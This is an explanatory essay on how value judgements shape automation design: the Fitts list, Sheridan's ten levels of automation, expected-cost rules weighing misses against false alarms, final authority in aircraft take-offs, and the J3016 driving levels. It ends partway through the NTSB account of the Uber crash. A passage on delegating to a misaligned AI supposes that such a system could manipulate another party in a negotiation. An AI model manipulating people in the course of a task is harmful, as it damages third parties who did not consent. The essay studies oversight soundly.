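# Value judgements in decisions about what to automate and how much autonomy to give a machine

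## Levels of automation and the value judgements they contain

Automation is the transfer of all or part of a task from a person to a machine. It is usually partial. An autopilot can hold an aircraft's altitude while the pilot steers, and software in a benefits office can calculate a payment that an official then signs. The designer of such a system decides which functions to give to people and which to machines, which engineers call function allocation. The designer also chooses the level of automation, which is how much of each task the machine does without a person. Levels range from a machine that offers no help to one that acts without involving the person.

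Engineers usually defend decisions about automation with figures for speed, error and cost. The figures matter, but somebody must first decide which errors and whose costs count, who answers for a failure, and whether anyone may overrule the machine. These are value judgements, and a design relies on them even when nobody has written them down.

### Dividing work between people and machines

The study of function allocation began with air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the future of air navigation, and one chapter listed eleven comparisons between people and machines. It described people as better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. It described the machines of the day as better at responding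 quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Later writers nicknamed it the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) found that engineers still use it.

The eleven statements are empirical, and the report presents them as likely to become outdated, since nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. The rule that readers took from the list is not empirical in the same way. Taken literally, the rule is to automate whatever the machine does better, which makes performance the deciding criterion. De Winter and Dodou, who defend the list, define performance as precision, power, speed and cost. They also name what the list omits, including job satisfaction,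 fatigue, safety and social values. They find these omissions acceptable because they read the list as a scientific theory that explains the allocations engineers actually make, not as a manual for making them. A designer who does use it as a manual in effect gives job satisfaction no weight.

Comparing people with machines also involves a value judgement. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), published on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, describes the discipline's early aim of making people perform more reliably, like the machines beside them. On this view, the machine is the standard and the person needs improving, through training, design or automation. Fitts himself later criticised the attempt to make a list, calling it "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

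Comparing abilities is only one way to divide the work. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, sets out three traditional strategies, following a classification by the engineer William Rouse:

- Comparison allocation gives each function to the more capable party.
- Leftover allocation gives the machine everything that technology can automate, and people get the rest.
- Economic allocation gives the function to the cheaper party, so a person keeps the job if automating it would cost more than a wage.

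The three allocation strategies produce different workplaces at the same telephone helpline. Comparison allocation might send distressed callers to human staff because people calm them better. Leftover allocation sends those callers to the software as soon as it can hold a conversation, and under economic allocation the choice depends on the licence fee. Comparison allocation gives priority to quality of performance, while economic allocation gives priority to low cost for whoever pays for the system, which may leave out the time callers lose. A designer who follows the leftover strategy also makes a value judgement, though it may not look like one, by treating human work as something to remove wherever possible and giving no weight to whether a person can do the remaining job well.

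That last omission has practical consequences, which the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), probably the most cited paper on the subject. A designer automates most of the work and leaves the operator with the tasks that are hard to automate, including watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. Skills fade without practice, and monitoring is tiring. The operator of a highly automated plant therefore needs more training than before, for rare and critical interventions. As de Winter and Dodou point out, the Fitts report had already urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. It had also warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their skill in manual flying.

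People who check a machine's output, rather than wait for it to break down, are prone to a related weakness called automation bias, the tendency to follow that output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A designer who adds a human check has therefore not yet shown that the check works. If the person who checks the output also takes the blame, the leftover strategy has allocated responsibility along with the work. Inagaki observes that operators under such schemes may not know whether they or the automation are responsible for a function.

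### The ten levels and the passing of final authority

Assigning a whole function to either a person or a machine is crude, because a machine can also advise, propose, or act unless a person vetoes the action. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank arranged these possibilities on a scale of ten levels, which Sheridan simplified in 1992. The table paraphrases the later version and applies it to an airline's app after the airline cancels a passenger's flight.

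| Level | What the machine does | The cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The passenger searches for a seat herself |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The app lists every free seat |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The app shows three flights |
| 4 | Suggests one | The app recommends one flight |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The app books that flight when she taps "yes" |
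| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The app books it in thirty minutes unless she taps "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The app books it and sends her a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | She finds out if she looks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the machine so decides | The app may or may not tell her |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The app books a seat and takes no account of her wishes |

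Suppose the passenger is in a meeting with her phone switched off. At level 5 she comes out with no seat, and the last good flight may have gone. At level 6 she comes out with a seat on the six o'clock flight the next morning, through a city she wanted to avoid. The designer of the level 5 system took her silence as refusal, and the designer of the level 6 system took it as consent. Each choice is a judgement about which risk a passenger should bear when she misses a message, not an engineering fact.

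Final authority is the power to have one's decision prevail when person and machine disagree. On Inagaki's account, the human operator has it up to level 5 and loses it from level 6 upwards. The passenger at level 6 still wins any disagreement that she joins in time, but her authority now expires after thirty minutes and depends on her noticing the message and understanding it. Designers mark the same boundary with the terms "human in the loop", for a person whose approval the machine waits for, and "human on the loop", for a person who monitors the machine and can intervene, but whose approval it doesn't need.

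A system's level can also overstate how much control people have. Inagaki assigns level 4 to the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, because it only advises and the pilots fly the manoeuvre. But pilots are supposed to start that manoeuvre within five seconds and may disregard the advice only when they are definitely sure it is wrong, so they formally have full authority but little room to use it in practice. Experts also do not always agree on a system's level. Inagaki assigns level 6 to a system that pulls a combat aircraft up if the pilot ignores a ground warning, while Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) assign it level 7 in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

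Many human factors researchers hold that a person should always keep final authority, a principle they call human-centred automation. Inagaki calls it reasonable but gives reasons to doubt that it holds everywhere. One comes from Rouse, who argued that people most need a machine's help when they are least able to ask for it. Another is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots applied maximum thrust immediately after a ground-proximity alert, but forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended earlier. Inagaki judges that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash and would have helped the pilots do what they were trying to do. Laboratory results are mixed. Participants in one study managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to call on automation, but tired participants in another failed to switch it on when they should have.

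Parasuraman and colleagues added a second refinement by distinguishing four functions that a machine may take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function has its own level of automation. The airline's app might gather seat data and predict missed connections without human help, but leave the choice of flight to the passenger. This allows designers to automate the harmless parts heavily and keep people in charge of the rest, though it is less obvious than it seems which parts are harmless. Inagaki gives the example of some airliners in which, if an engine catches fire during take-off, the automation delays the fire bell until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until some seconds have passed. The system only handles information, but someone has decided that a pilot is better off not hearing the bell during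 those seconds.

### How a design carries values

A normative assumption is a judgement about what is good, fair or permissible that a design relies on, whether or not anyone has stated it. Unlike an empirical assumption, it cannot be refuted by measurement. "Reviewers catch most errors" is empirical, because we can test it by planting errors in a batch of cases and counting how many the reviewers find. "A reviewer should answer for what they approve" is normative, but evidence still affects how defensible it is. If the count shows that reviewers under time pressure miss nine errors in ten, it becomes much harder to justify holding them responsible, because most people think it unfair to blame someone for what they had no real chance to prevent. In bad designs, a rule about who is to blame is often mistaken for a finding about who is in control.

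Philosophers of technology have argued for decades over whether an object can embody a value judgement. Langdon Winner argued that it can in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. The machine was expensive and suited large, concentrated farms, so its spread favoured big growers over small ones and put many farm workers out of work. Winner did not claim that anyone plotted this. He argued that the research already favoured some interests over others before any grower bought the machine, because the researchers judged progress by yield and labour cost. Ibo van de Poel gave a stricter account in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2020). He holds that a system embodies a value only if someone designed it for that value and its proper use tends to bring the value about. He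 distinguishes embodied values from those that designers merely intended and those that people realise in practice.

A machine's design can contain value judgements even though only people have values. The standard objection is that a tool such as a kitchen knife is neutral and its user supplies the purpose. Neither Winner nor van de Poel needs to claim that an app that books flights cares about anything. Its designers have values, and their decisions limit what users can do with it. A passenger who believes strongly that silence is not consent cannot turn a level 6 app into a level 5 app unless the designer has included a setting for it. Users do have some influence over the result. For example, an official who approves every case unread defeats a design meant for careful review. Van de Poel's distinction between intended and realised values is useful for such cases, because a designer's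 good intentions are weak evidence of the values realised in use.

### The claim to an objective basis

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. Parasuraman repeated the claim in his own review, *Designing automation for human use* (2000). The model's primary criteria are the effects of automation on human performance, of which the review lists four: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability, the risks or costs of its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits into other systems.

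Most of these are measurable, and a designer who measures them will do better than one who guesses. Several of them, however, already weigh one good against another:

- The costs of decisions and actions are the plainest case. To add up a delay, an injury and a wrongly refused payment, someone must put them on one scale and decide whose losses go into the sum.
- Reliability appears more technical, but a single error rate merges false alarms with missed dangers. A system tuned to produce fewer of one usually produces more of the other, and they tend to fall on different people.
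- Loss of skill sets performance today against the ability to cope without the machine years from now.
- Workload can be measured, but the level at which it becomes unacceptable depends on what an employer may ask of an operator.

Inagaki reports a simulation, carried out with Furukawa and Niwa, of an emergency in a nuclear power plant. A tube in a steam generator ruptures, and the crew must shut off coolant at a particular pipe. The researchers compared automation levels 5, 6 and 7 under varying reliability of people and machines. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, and level 7 gave the best result for the operators' cognitive workload. The researchers could have expressed workload as a peak, an average, a total or the time spent above a threshold. Each result is as objective as the model behind it, but running the simulation again could not show whether a plant should prefer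 the faster procedure or the less burdened operator. That depends on what the plant's owners, workers and neighbours have reason to want, and on which of them has a say.

The model's best-known application also depended on a value judgement. A committee of the US National Research Council considered levels of automation for new air traffic control systems. In Sheridan's account, which Inagaki quotes, the committee decided "after much debate" that machines could and should do most of the gathering and analysis of information, while human controllers should keep most decisions. The committee may well have been right, but its judgement about who should do what came from the debate, which the four functions and the criteria had helped to organise.

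A weaker reading of "objective basis" is still defensible. If it means that designers should state their criteria openly and measure what they can, the model improves on habit and salesmanship, but the measurements do not determine the level of automation. Practitioners sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat values as one more item on a list. Usability BoK's *Function Allocation*, a reference page for designers, lists human values and ethical issues beside error rates, costs and hazards. It also includes people's desire to perform the function, which the Fitts list left out. But values also enter earlier, when someone chooses which errors and costs to list. Sheridan and Parasuraman went further than the model and proposed an expected-value rule, which reduces the choice between person and machine to arithmetic.

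### The dispute over whether levels are useful

Some researchers would discard the scale altogether. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods object to the idea of substitution behind it, the assumption that a machine can take over a piece of work and leave the rest unchanged. They argue that automation changes the work itself and that people adapt their skills and routines to it. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and colleagues similarly attacked what they called myths of autonomy in 2013. Johnson's method of "coactive design" starts with how person and machine depend on each other during a task, then works out what each must be able to see, predict and direct in the other.

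In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects instead that a single scale wrongly implies that more automation always means less human control. Modern cameras and lifts are highly automated, yet their users still feel in charge of them. He therefore proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and urges designers to aim high on both when a task is complex and poorly understood. He makes exceptions for airbags, which must deploy without human input, and for piano playing, which people want to do themselves. The critics agree on abandoning the single scale, but much less on what should replace it. Shneiderman rejects the teammate metaphor that Johnson and colleagues favour, because he thinks computers are tools and never teammates.

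Jamieson and Skraaning make the empirical case against levels in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Researchers had hoped that a system's level of automation would predict its operators' performance, workload and understanding of the situation. A meta-analysis of eighteen experiments by Onnasch and colleagues seemed to support this. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of those experiments used anyone other than students. Across those four and their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, most of the correlations between level and these outcomes were zero. Two studies found strong effects on routine performance, but in opposite directions. Five studies are weak evidence for any general law, including one that levels never matter, but they do give reason to doubt confident predictions about cockpits and control rooms.

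Jamieson and Skraaning add evidence from practice. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines started with a strict hierarchy of levels for their pilots but dropped it, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

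David Kaber, to whom Jamieson and Skraaning were replying, defends levels of automation on practical grounds. He concedes that the experiments conflict, but he still finds levels useful, would refine them, and warns against discarding them before a replacement exists. He cites the car industry's adoption of six driving levels as a sign that they meet a need. Researchers have since proposed five levels for AI agents. De Winter and Dodou argue that the critics' theories of teamwork and complementarity do not help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function, and are so general that hardly any result could refute them. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that levels are a poor predictor even if nothing better exists.

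The critics have the stronger case on prediction, at least for complex work. But the scale can also describe how a system works, such as whether it waits for a person's approval before acting or acts unless someone objects. This matters to the people affected whether or not it predicts anyone's workload. Sheridan seems to have meant the scale as little more than such a description, and Shneiderman quotes him as surprised that people had taken the published levels so seriously. Used this way, a level describes one function of a system at a time, and a higher number does not mean a better system.

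### Four questions to put to any automated system

A level is incomplete even as a description. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, one criticism that Kaber himself lists is that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. If two benefits offices ran identical software at level 5, one could discipline the official for a wrong approval while the other compensated the claimant and repaired the software.

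The judgements that a level leaves open fall into three families. Judgements of efficiency concern what counts as better and for whom. Judgements of accountability concern who answers for errors. The third family is the division of agency, meaning who may decide, veto or contest. Four questions bring them to the surface:

1. Against what baseline, and by whose costs, did someone judge the chosen level better? The baseline is whatever the automated system is compared with.
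2. Who answers for errors, and could they have prevented them?
3. Who holds the power to decide, to veto or to contest?
4. Could anyone have tested the assumption before deployment?

The airline's level 6 app is a clear improvement on a queue at the service desk. Its advantage over a level 5 app that sends a second reminder is less certain, and much of it may consist of the airline's savings on telephone staff. If the new flight is useless to the passenger, the airline can say that she had thirty minutes to refuse it, even if her phone was off the whole time. Her power to contest the booking depends on whether she can cancel it without a fee. Before launch, the airline could have run a trial and counted how many passengers reversed the app's choice. A high count would have been a strong reason to return to level 5, but even a low count would not have settled whether the airline may treat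 a passenger's silence as agreement.

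## A formula for choosing between human and machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures and respond to them. The rule comes from expected-value decision theory, which ranks options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The rule models both the person and the machine as detectors that make two kinds of error, misses (real failures they overlook) and false alarms (responses to failures that haven't happened).

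### The rule and a worked example

The rule needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that a failure is present in any one case, so 1 − p is the probability that the case is normal.
- m is the miss rate, the share of failures that the detector overlooks.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases in which the detector raises an alarm.
- Cm is the cost of one miss.
- Cf is the cost of one false alarm.

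A miss requires a failure and a detector that overlooks it, so its probability is p·m. A false alarm requires a normal case and a detector that responds anyway, which has probability (1 − p)·f. Multiplying each probability by its cost gives the expected cost per case:

expected cost = p·m·Cm + (1 − p)·f·Cf

Sheridan and Parasuraman also count the benefits of correct decisions. The formula needs no separate terms for these if Cm is the difference in value between missing a failure and catching it, and Cf is the difference in value between a false alarm and correctly doing nothing.

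Only m and f depend on who does the job. The method takes p and the costs as independent of that choice. The machine is the better choice when its expected cost is lower than the person's. If the machine misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, that condition becomes:

Cm / Cf > [(1 − p) / p] × [(machine's f − person's f) / (person's m − machine's m)]

Suppose a care home checks on its residents through the night, and on 2% of checks a resident has fallen ill or fallen out of bed. A night worker who looks in at the door misses 20% of these emergencies and calls the nurse needlessly on 1% of normal checks. A bedside sensor misses 5% of emergencies and calls the nurse needlessly on 6% of normal checks. In 10,000 checks, there are 200 emergencies and 9,800 normal checks. The table counts each false alarm as one unit of harm.

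| Per 10,000 checks | Night worker | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | 588 |
| Total cost if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 498 | 688 |
| Total cost if a miss is 30 times as bad | 1,298 | 888 |

The sensor prevents 30 misses but adds 490 false alarms, so it is worth having only if one miss is at least 490 ÷ 30, or about 16.3, times as bad as one false alarm. With the same error rates, the home should keep the night worker if a miss is 10 times as bad and install the sensor if it is 30 times as bad.

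Facts can change the answer too. If only 1% of checks found an emergency, the break-even ratio would rise to 33, and a home that put the ratio at 30 should keep its night worker. The answer also depends on what the sensor is compared with. If a second worker halved the number of misses without adding false alarms, the break-even ratio would be 49. A manager who compares the sensor with one overstretched worker has already ruled out better staffing.

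### Where the value judgements enter

The cost ratio is the most obvious value judgement. The home can price an ambulance or an hour of a nurse's time, but someone has to judge how many needless calls are as bad as one person lying on the floor until morning. The physical consequences of each error give some guidance. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) concerns software that looks for people near the track. A false alarm may only make the train brake and run late, which is a reason to weight misses much more heavily. But the paper also cites earlier studies in which false alarms often harmed people's performance and their trust in automation more than misses did.

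The ratio also depends on whose costs it includes. If the manager counts only what the home pays, a needless call takes ten minutes of a nurse's time and a miss may cost the home nothing unless the family complains. The ratio could then be low enough to favour the night worker. A resident who fears falling would choose a much higher ratio, but a neighbour who sleeps badly and wakes whenever the nurse runs down the corridor might not.

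Even if the harms to everybody count, it isn't obvious that they can be added together. Under the formula, enough small disturbances to many people can outweigh a serious harm to one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), with the example of a man suffering painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Scanlon argued that we should rescue him even if that means interrupting the broadcast, however many people are watching. Applied to the care home, his view suggests comparing the most serious complaint on each side instead of the totals, which favours the sensor. But the home is choosing between risks and does not know who will fall, and philosophers who share Scanlon's view disagree about such cases.

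Rights are also difficult to fit into the formula. If the sensor records sound in the bedroom, the home could put a price on the loss of privacy and add it to the sensor's total, but a resident might object that nobody may record her without her consent, whatever the total. Some people similarly refuse to hand over certain tasks however well the machine performs. An infinite price would not represent the resident's objection properly, because any option with even a tiny chance of breaching the right would then have an infinite expected cost, and the formula could not rank such options against each other. It makes more sense to treat the right as a constraint, by removing the recording sensor from the list and applying the formula to the remaining options.

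Assuming that an error is equally bad whether a person or a machine makes it is another value judgement. A family might feel differently about a fall that a tired worker missed and one that a sensor missed after the home had cut the night shift. The pattern of errors may also differ. If the sensor responds poorly to residents who weigh very little, it will miss the same few people night after night, and the average miss rate of 5% won't show this.

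### How people respond to false alarms

The formula also leaves out how nurses respond to the alarm. In the example, only 190 of the sensor's 778 calls, about a quarter, are for real emergencies, compared with 160 of the night worker's 258. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore automated advice. It adds that the problem gets worse when the hazard is rare and the designer wants few misses, as in the care home. If nurses ignored one sensor call in six, whether real or not, the home would miss about 21% of emergencies, slightly more than with the night worker. A designer therefore needs to measure the error rates of the sensor and the nurses together, because a laboratory test of the sensor alone would be misleading.

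### When a human check is worth having

Instead of choosing between the two, a designer can let the machine propose an action and have a person approve it, as at level 5 of the ten-level scale. The same arithmetic shows when this is worthwhile. A check is worth having only if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of reviewing plus the cost of the harmless actions it blocks:

harm probability × catch rate × loss > cost of review + expected cost of wrongly blocked actions

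The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. A simpler rule is to review an action whenever its expected harm exceeds the cost of review, which amounts to setting the catch rate at 100%.

Suppose a charity's software sends emergency grants to households, and one grant in a hundred goes to the wrong account, at a loss of £2,000. A reviewer costs £4 per grant and catches half of these mistakes, so each review prevents an expected loss of £10. The reviewer also delays 3% of correct grants, and each delay costs the household £100 in late fees and borrowing. This adds an average of £2.97 per grant, bringing the total cost to £6.97, so the check is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if the catch rate fell below about 35%. But if the charity left out the households' costs, the check would appear worthwhile at any catch rate above 20%. Between 20% and 35%, the check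 would cost households more than the charity's net saving.

A high catch rate is not enough either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that, without a limit or cost on false alarms, a reviewer could detect every error by rejecting everything. A reviewer who blocked every grant would prevent an expected loss of £20 per grant, at a cost of £103. The paper also models detection as depending on three sources of evidence: a fixed baseline, human skill applied over a number of inspection steps, and an automated checker that may be working or disrupted. Human skill adds little when a working checker finds most errors, but it may provide most of the remaining evidence when the checker fails. A calculation based only on days when the checker works can therefore undervalue the reviewer.

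AI agents carry out long chains of actions, which makes the effort of reviewing their work harder to ignore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every action in a chain, and recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) treats the choice as a scheduling problem. The person reviews only some stages of the work, and the best schedule minimises the sum of the review costs and the loss from work that departs from what the person wanted. Reviewers also have limited capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer, above which the operator should slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add staff.

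In some systems, the reviewer's best policy is always to agree with the machine. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) works through a case in which an alert tells a control room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Inspecting an empty container wastes 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The alert is so reliable that the operator minimises expected cost by always following it, even when he suspects it is false. The paper measures his responsibility by his causal contribution to the outcome, which is therefore zero. A manager could still discipline him for the lost milk, even though he followed the best policy given the company's own costs.

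### The rejected take-off and final authority

The milk operator loses little by following the machine, because he has time to think about it. Inagaki studied a case in which the operator has almost no time to think, an engine failure while an aircraft accelerates for take-off. The pilot should abort if the speed is below a threshold called V1, and otherwise should continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and start to slow the aircraft. The alert may also be false, and the pilot may be unable to tell, because a blown tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure.

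Inagaki assigned losses to wrong and late decisions and calculated the expected loss once an alert has sounded. He concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot may hesitate because he cannot tell whether the engine has failed.
- Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

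This counts against treating a person's final authority as a rule without exceptions. Near V1, waiting for the pilot is itself a decision with an expected loss, and passengers bear much of it. A defender of the principle could reply that better design would let pilots keep their authority. The "engine failure" message means "abort" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under extreme time pressure. In Inagaki's model, pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display supported the decision directly, for example by showing "Go" or "Abort". Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this experimentally in 1999 and found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

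Inagaki calls his result a proof, and it is one, given his assumptions about losses and probabilities. He argues that "dogmatic or qualitative discussions" can never settle who should have authority. He is right that only quantitative work can estimate the loss the principle causes, but whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on matters he leaves to designers, such as how people respond when automation overrides them for safety reasons. He also warns that computers fail, so pilots may have to monitor a computer that holds this authority, which adds to their work.

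Giving a machine authority doesn't automatically transfer responsibility to it. Pilots usually bear full responsibility for the decision to abort or continue. *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, in Aerospace America, covers a talk in which Pritchett described a legal and ethical gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation regulations. If an airline gave the computer authority near V1 but left the pilot responsible, the pilot would answer for a decision that the system had prevented him from making. Inagaki's model shows who should decide if the aim is to minimise expected loss, but it has no term for responsibility.

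### Delegating to a system with different aims

Inagaki's computer and pilot serve the same goal, which is for the aircraft to stop or fly safely. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate to an AI system whose aims may differ from her own. In their analysis, she is uncertain about three properties of the system: how accurate its beliefs are, how well its values align with hers, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it.

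Herrmann and colleagues mainly distinguish between universal delegation, in which a person would hand over any decision to the system, and context-specific delegation, in which she hands over only decisions of a particular kind. For universal delegation, she must trust the system's beliefs completely, even if it shares her values. If she learns that its expectation of some quantity is at least t, hers must be at least t too. If its values may differ from hers, she must also come to agree with its preferences between acts once she learns its beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment.

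Context-specific delegation requires much less. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain only on days when it does rain, and 40% only on days when it does not. Someone who always thinks the chance is 50% should let the forecaster decide whether to buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, because the forecaster will do at least as well as she would, whatever the ticket costs. But on a 60% day the forecaster refuses a 90p ticket that is certain to pay. So she can rationally delegate to someone whose decisions she would sometimes overrule if she knew what the forecasts meant.

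Delegation can be rational even when the system is no more accurate than the person, if the system has access to more options. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, values and decision rule, and each may open boxes with uncertain payoffs. Alice can open three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67, and leaves the last one closed. Bob can open the same three and two more, with averages of 2.5 and 5. Herrmann and colleagues score each of them as the expected loss from wrong decisions minus the expected gain from right ones, so a lower score is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so she should delegate to him, even if he charges a fee, as long as the fee is smaller than the advantage he gives her.

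This removes Sheridan and Parasuraman's assumption that the probability of failure and the costs stay the same whoever responds. A system with greater reach can change both. It might enter high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never face, or use methods of manipulation that she lacks. Herrmann and colleagues accept that reach can make results much worse. The model also counts only the gains and losses of the person who delegates. If her system manipulates the other party to a negotiation, his loss does not affect the score unless she cares about it.

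The model also assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues concede is rarely true in practice, particularly of AI systems based on neural networks. They suggest that people could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but note that this becomes less feasible as the stakes rise.

### The case for writing the weights down

The best defence of these formulas is that people who decide without them still weigh one error against another. A care home that installs the sensor after an informal discussion has accepted 490 extra false alarms to prevent 30 misses. Unless it had some other reason, it has treated a miss as at least 16.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Once somebody works out this ratio, residents and their families can object to it. They can also separate a dispute about facts, such as how often the sensor misses a fall, from a dispute about how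 bad it is to miss one.

People choosing between the worker and the sensor don't need to agree on an exact ratio. Someone who puts it at 30 and someone who puts it at 300 both favour the sensor. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if their ratios were on opposite sides of 16.3. If a new sensor had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the worker, the ratio would not matter, although privacy and the loss of a job still might.

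The defence works only if the people affected can see the numbers. A ratio that a consultant enters in a spreadsheet is no easier to challenge than a manager's intuition, and may be harder because it looks technical. Costs that nobody entered are even harder to notice. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A home that wanted as few misses as possible, for example, would choose the sensor whatever the ratio.

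Before buying anything, the home could try the sensor alongside the night worker for a month to estimate the miss and false-alarm rates and see whether the nurses begin to ignore the calls. It could also ask residents how many disturbed nights they would accept to avoid one missed fall. Their answers would be better evidence than the manager's guess, but the home would still have to decide what to do about a resident who did not want a sensor in her room.

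## Partly automated cars and the driver who must take over

Most cars that can steer themselves still need a person in the driver's seat, because their software cannot handle every road. The manufacturer has to decide whether that person must watch the road throughout or only stay ready to take over if the car signals. The usual vocabulary for this choice comes from SAE J3016, a classification that the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014 and has revised several times.

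### The driving levels and the duties they assign

J3016 has six levels, and their numbers do not correspond to those of Sheridan's ten-level scale. The table follows a summary by Lintern and Zhang, who analysed the driving levels in *Cognition, Technology & Work* in 2024.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves all the driving to the person | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving |
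| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the car and the road, and step in whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over on request, or if the car fails |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

The line between levels 2 and 3 matters most for responsibility. A level 2 driver has to notice a stopped lorry herself, even if the car gives no warning. A level 3 driver may look away until the car signals her to take over, so the manufacturer has to make sure the car detects the lorry.

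A car's sensors and software do not fully determine whether it is level 2 or level 3. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM by researchers in aviation and military automation, quotes the J3016 standard's statement that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's intent. In principle, a company could sell the same equipment as level 3, or as level 2 with an instruction to the driver to keep watching. SAE presents J3016 as a taxonomy that imposes no requirements, and the standard doesn't determine who pays after a crash. But a company that chooses level 2 gives its customer the duty to notice hazards.

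The driver of a level 2 car keeps final authority because she can override the car at any moment, but that authority is only useful if she notices a reason to use it. *Unsafe At Any Level* criticises level 2 as a case of leftover allocation because it leaves the driver to supervise the car for long periods.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

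| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
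| 1.2 | It recognised an imminent collision and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its software had detected her in time but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere but at a marked crossing. Yet Uber had used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely met them.

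Uber's engineers had chosen the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, not just to make the impact less severe.

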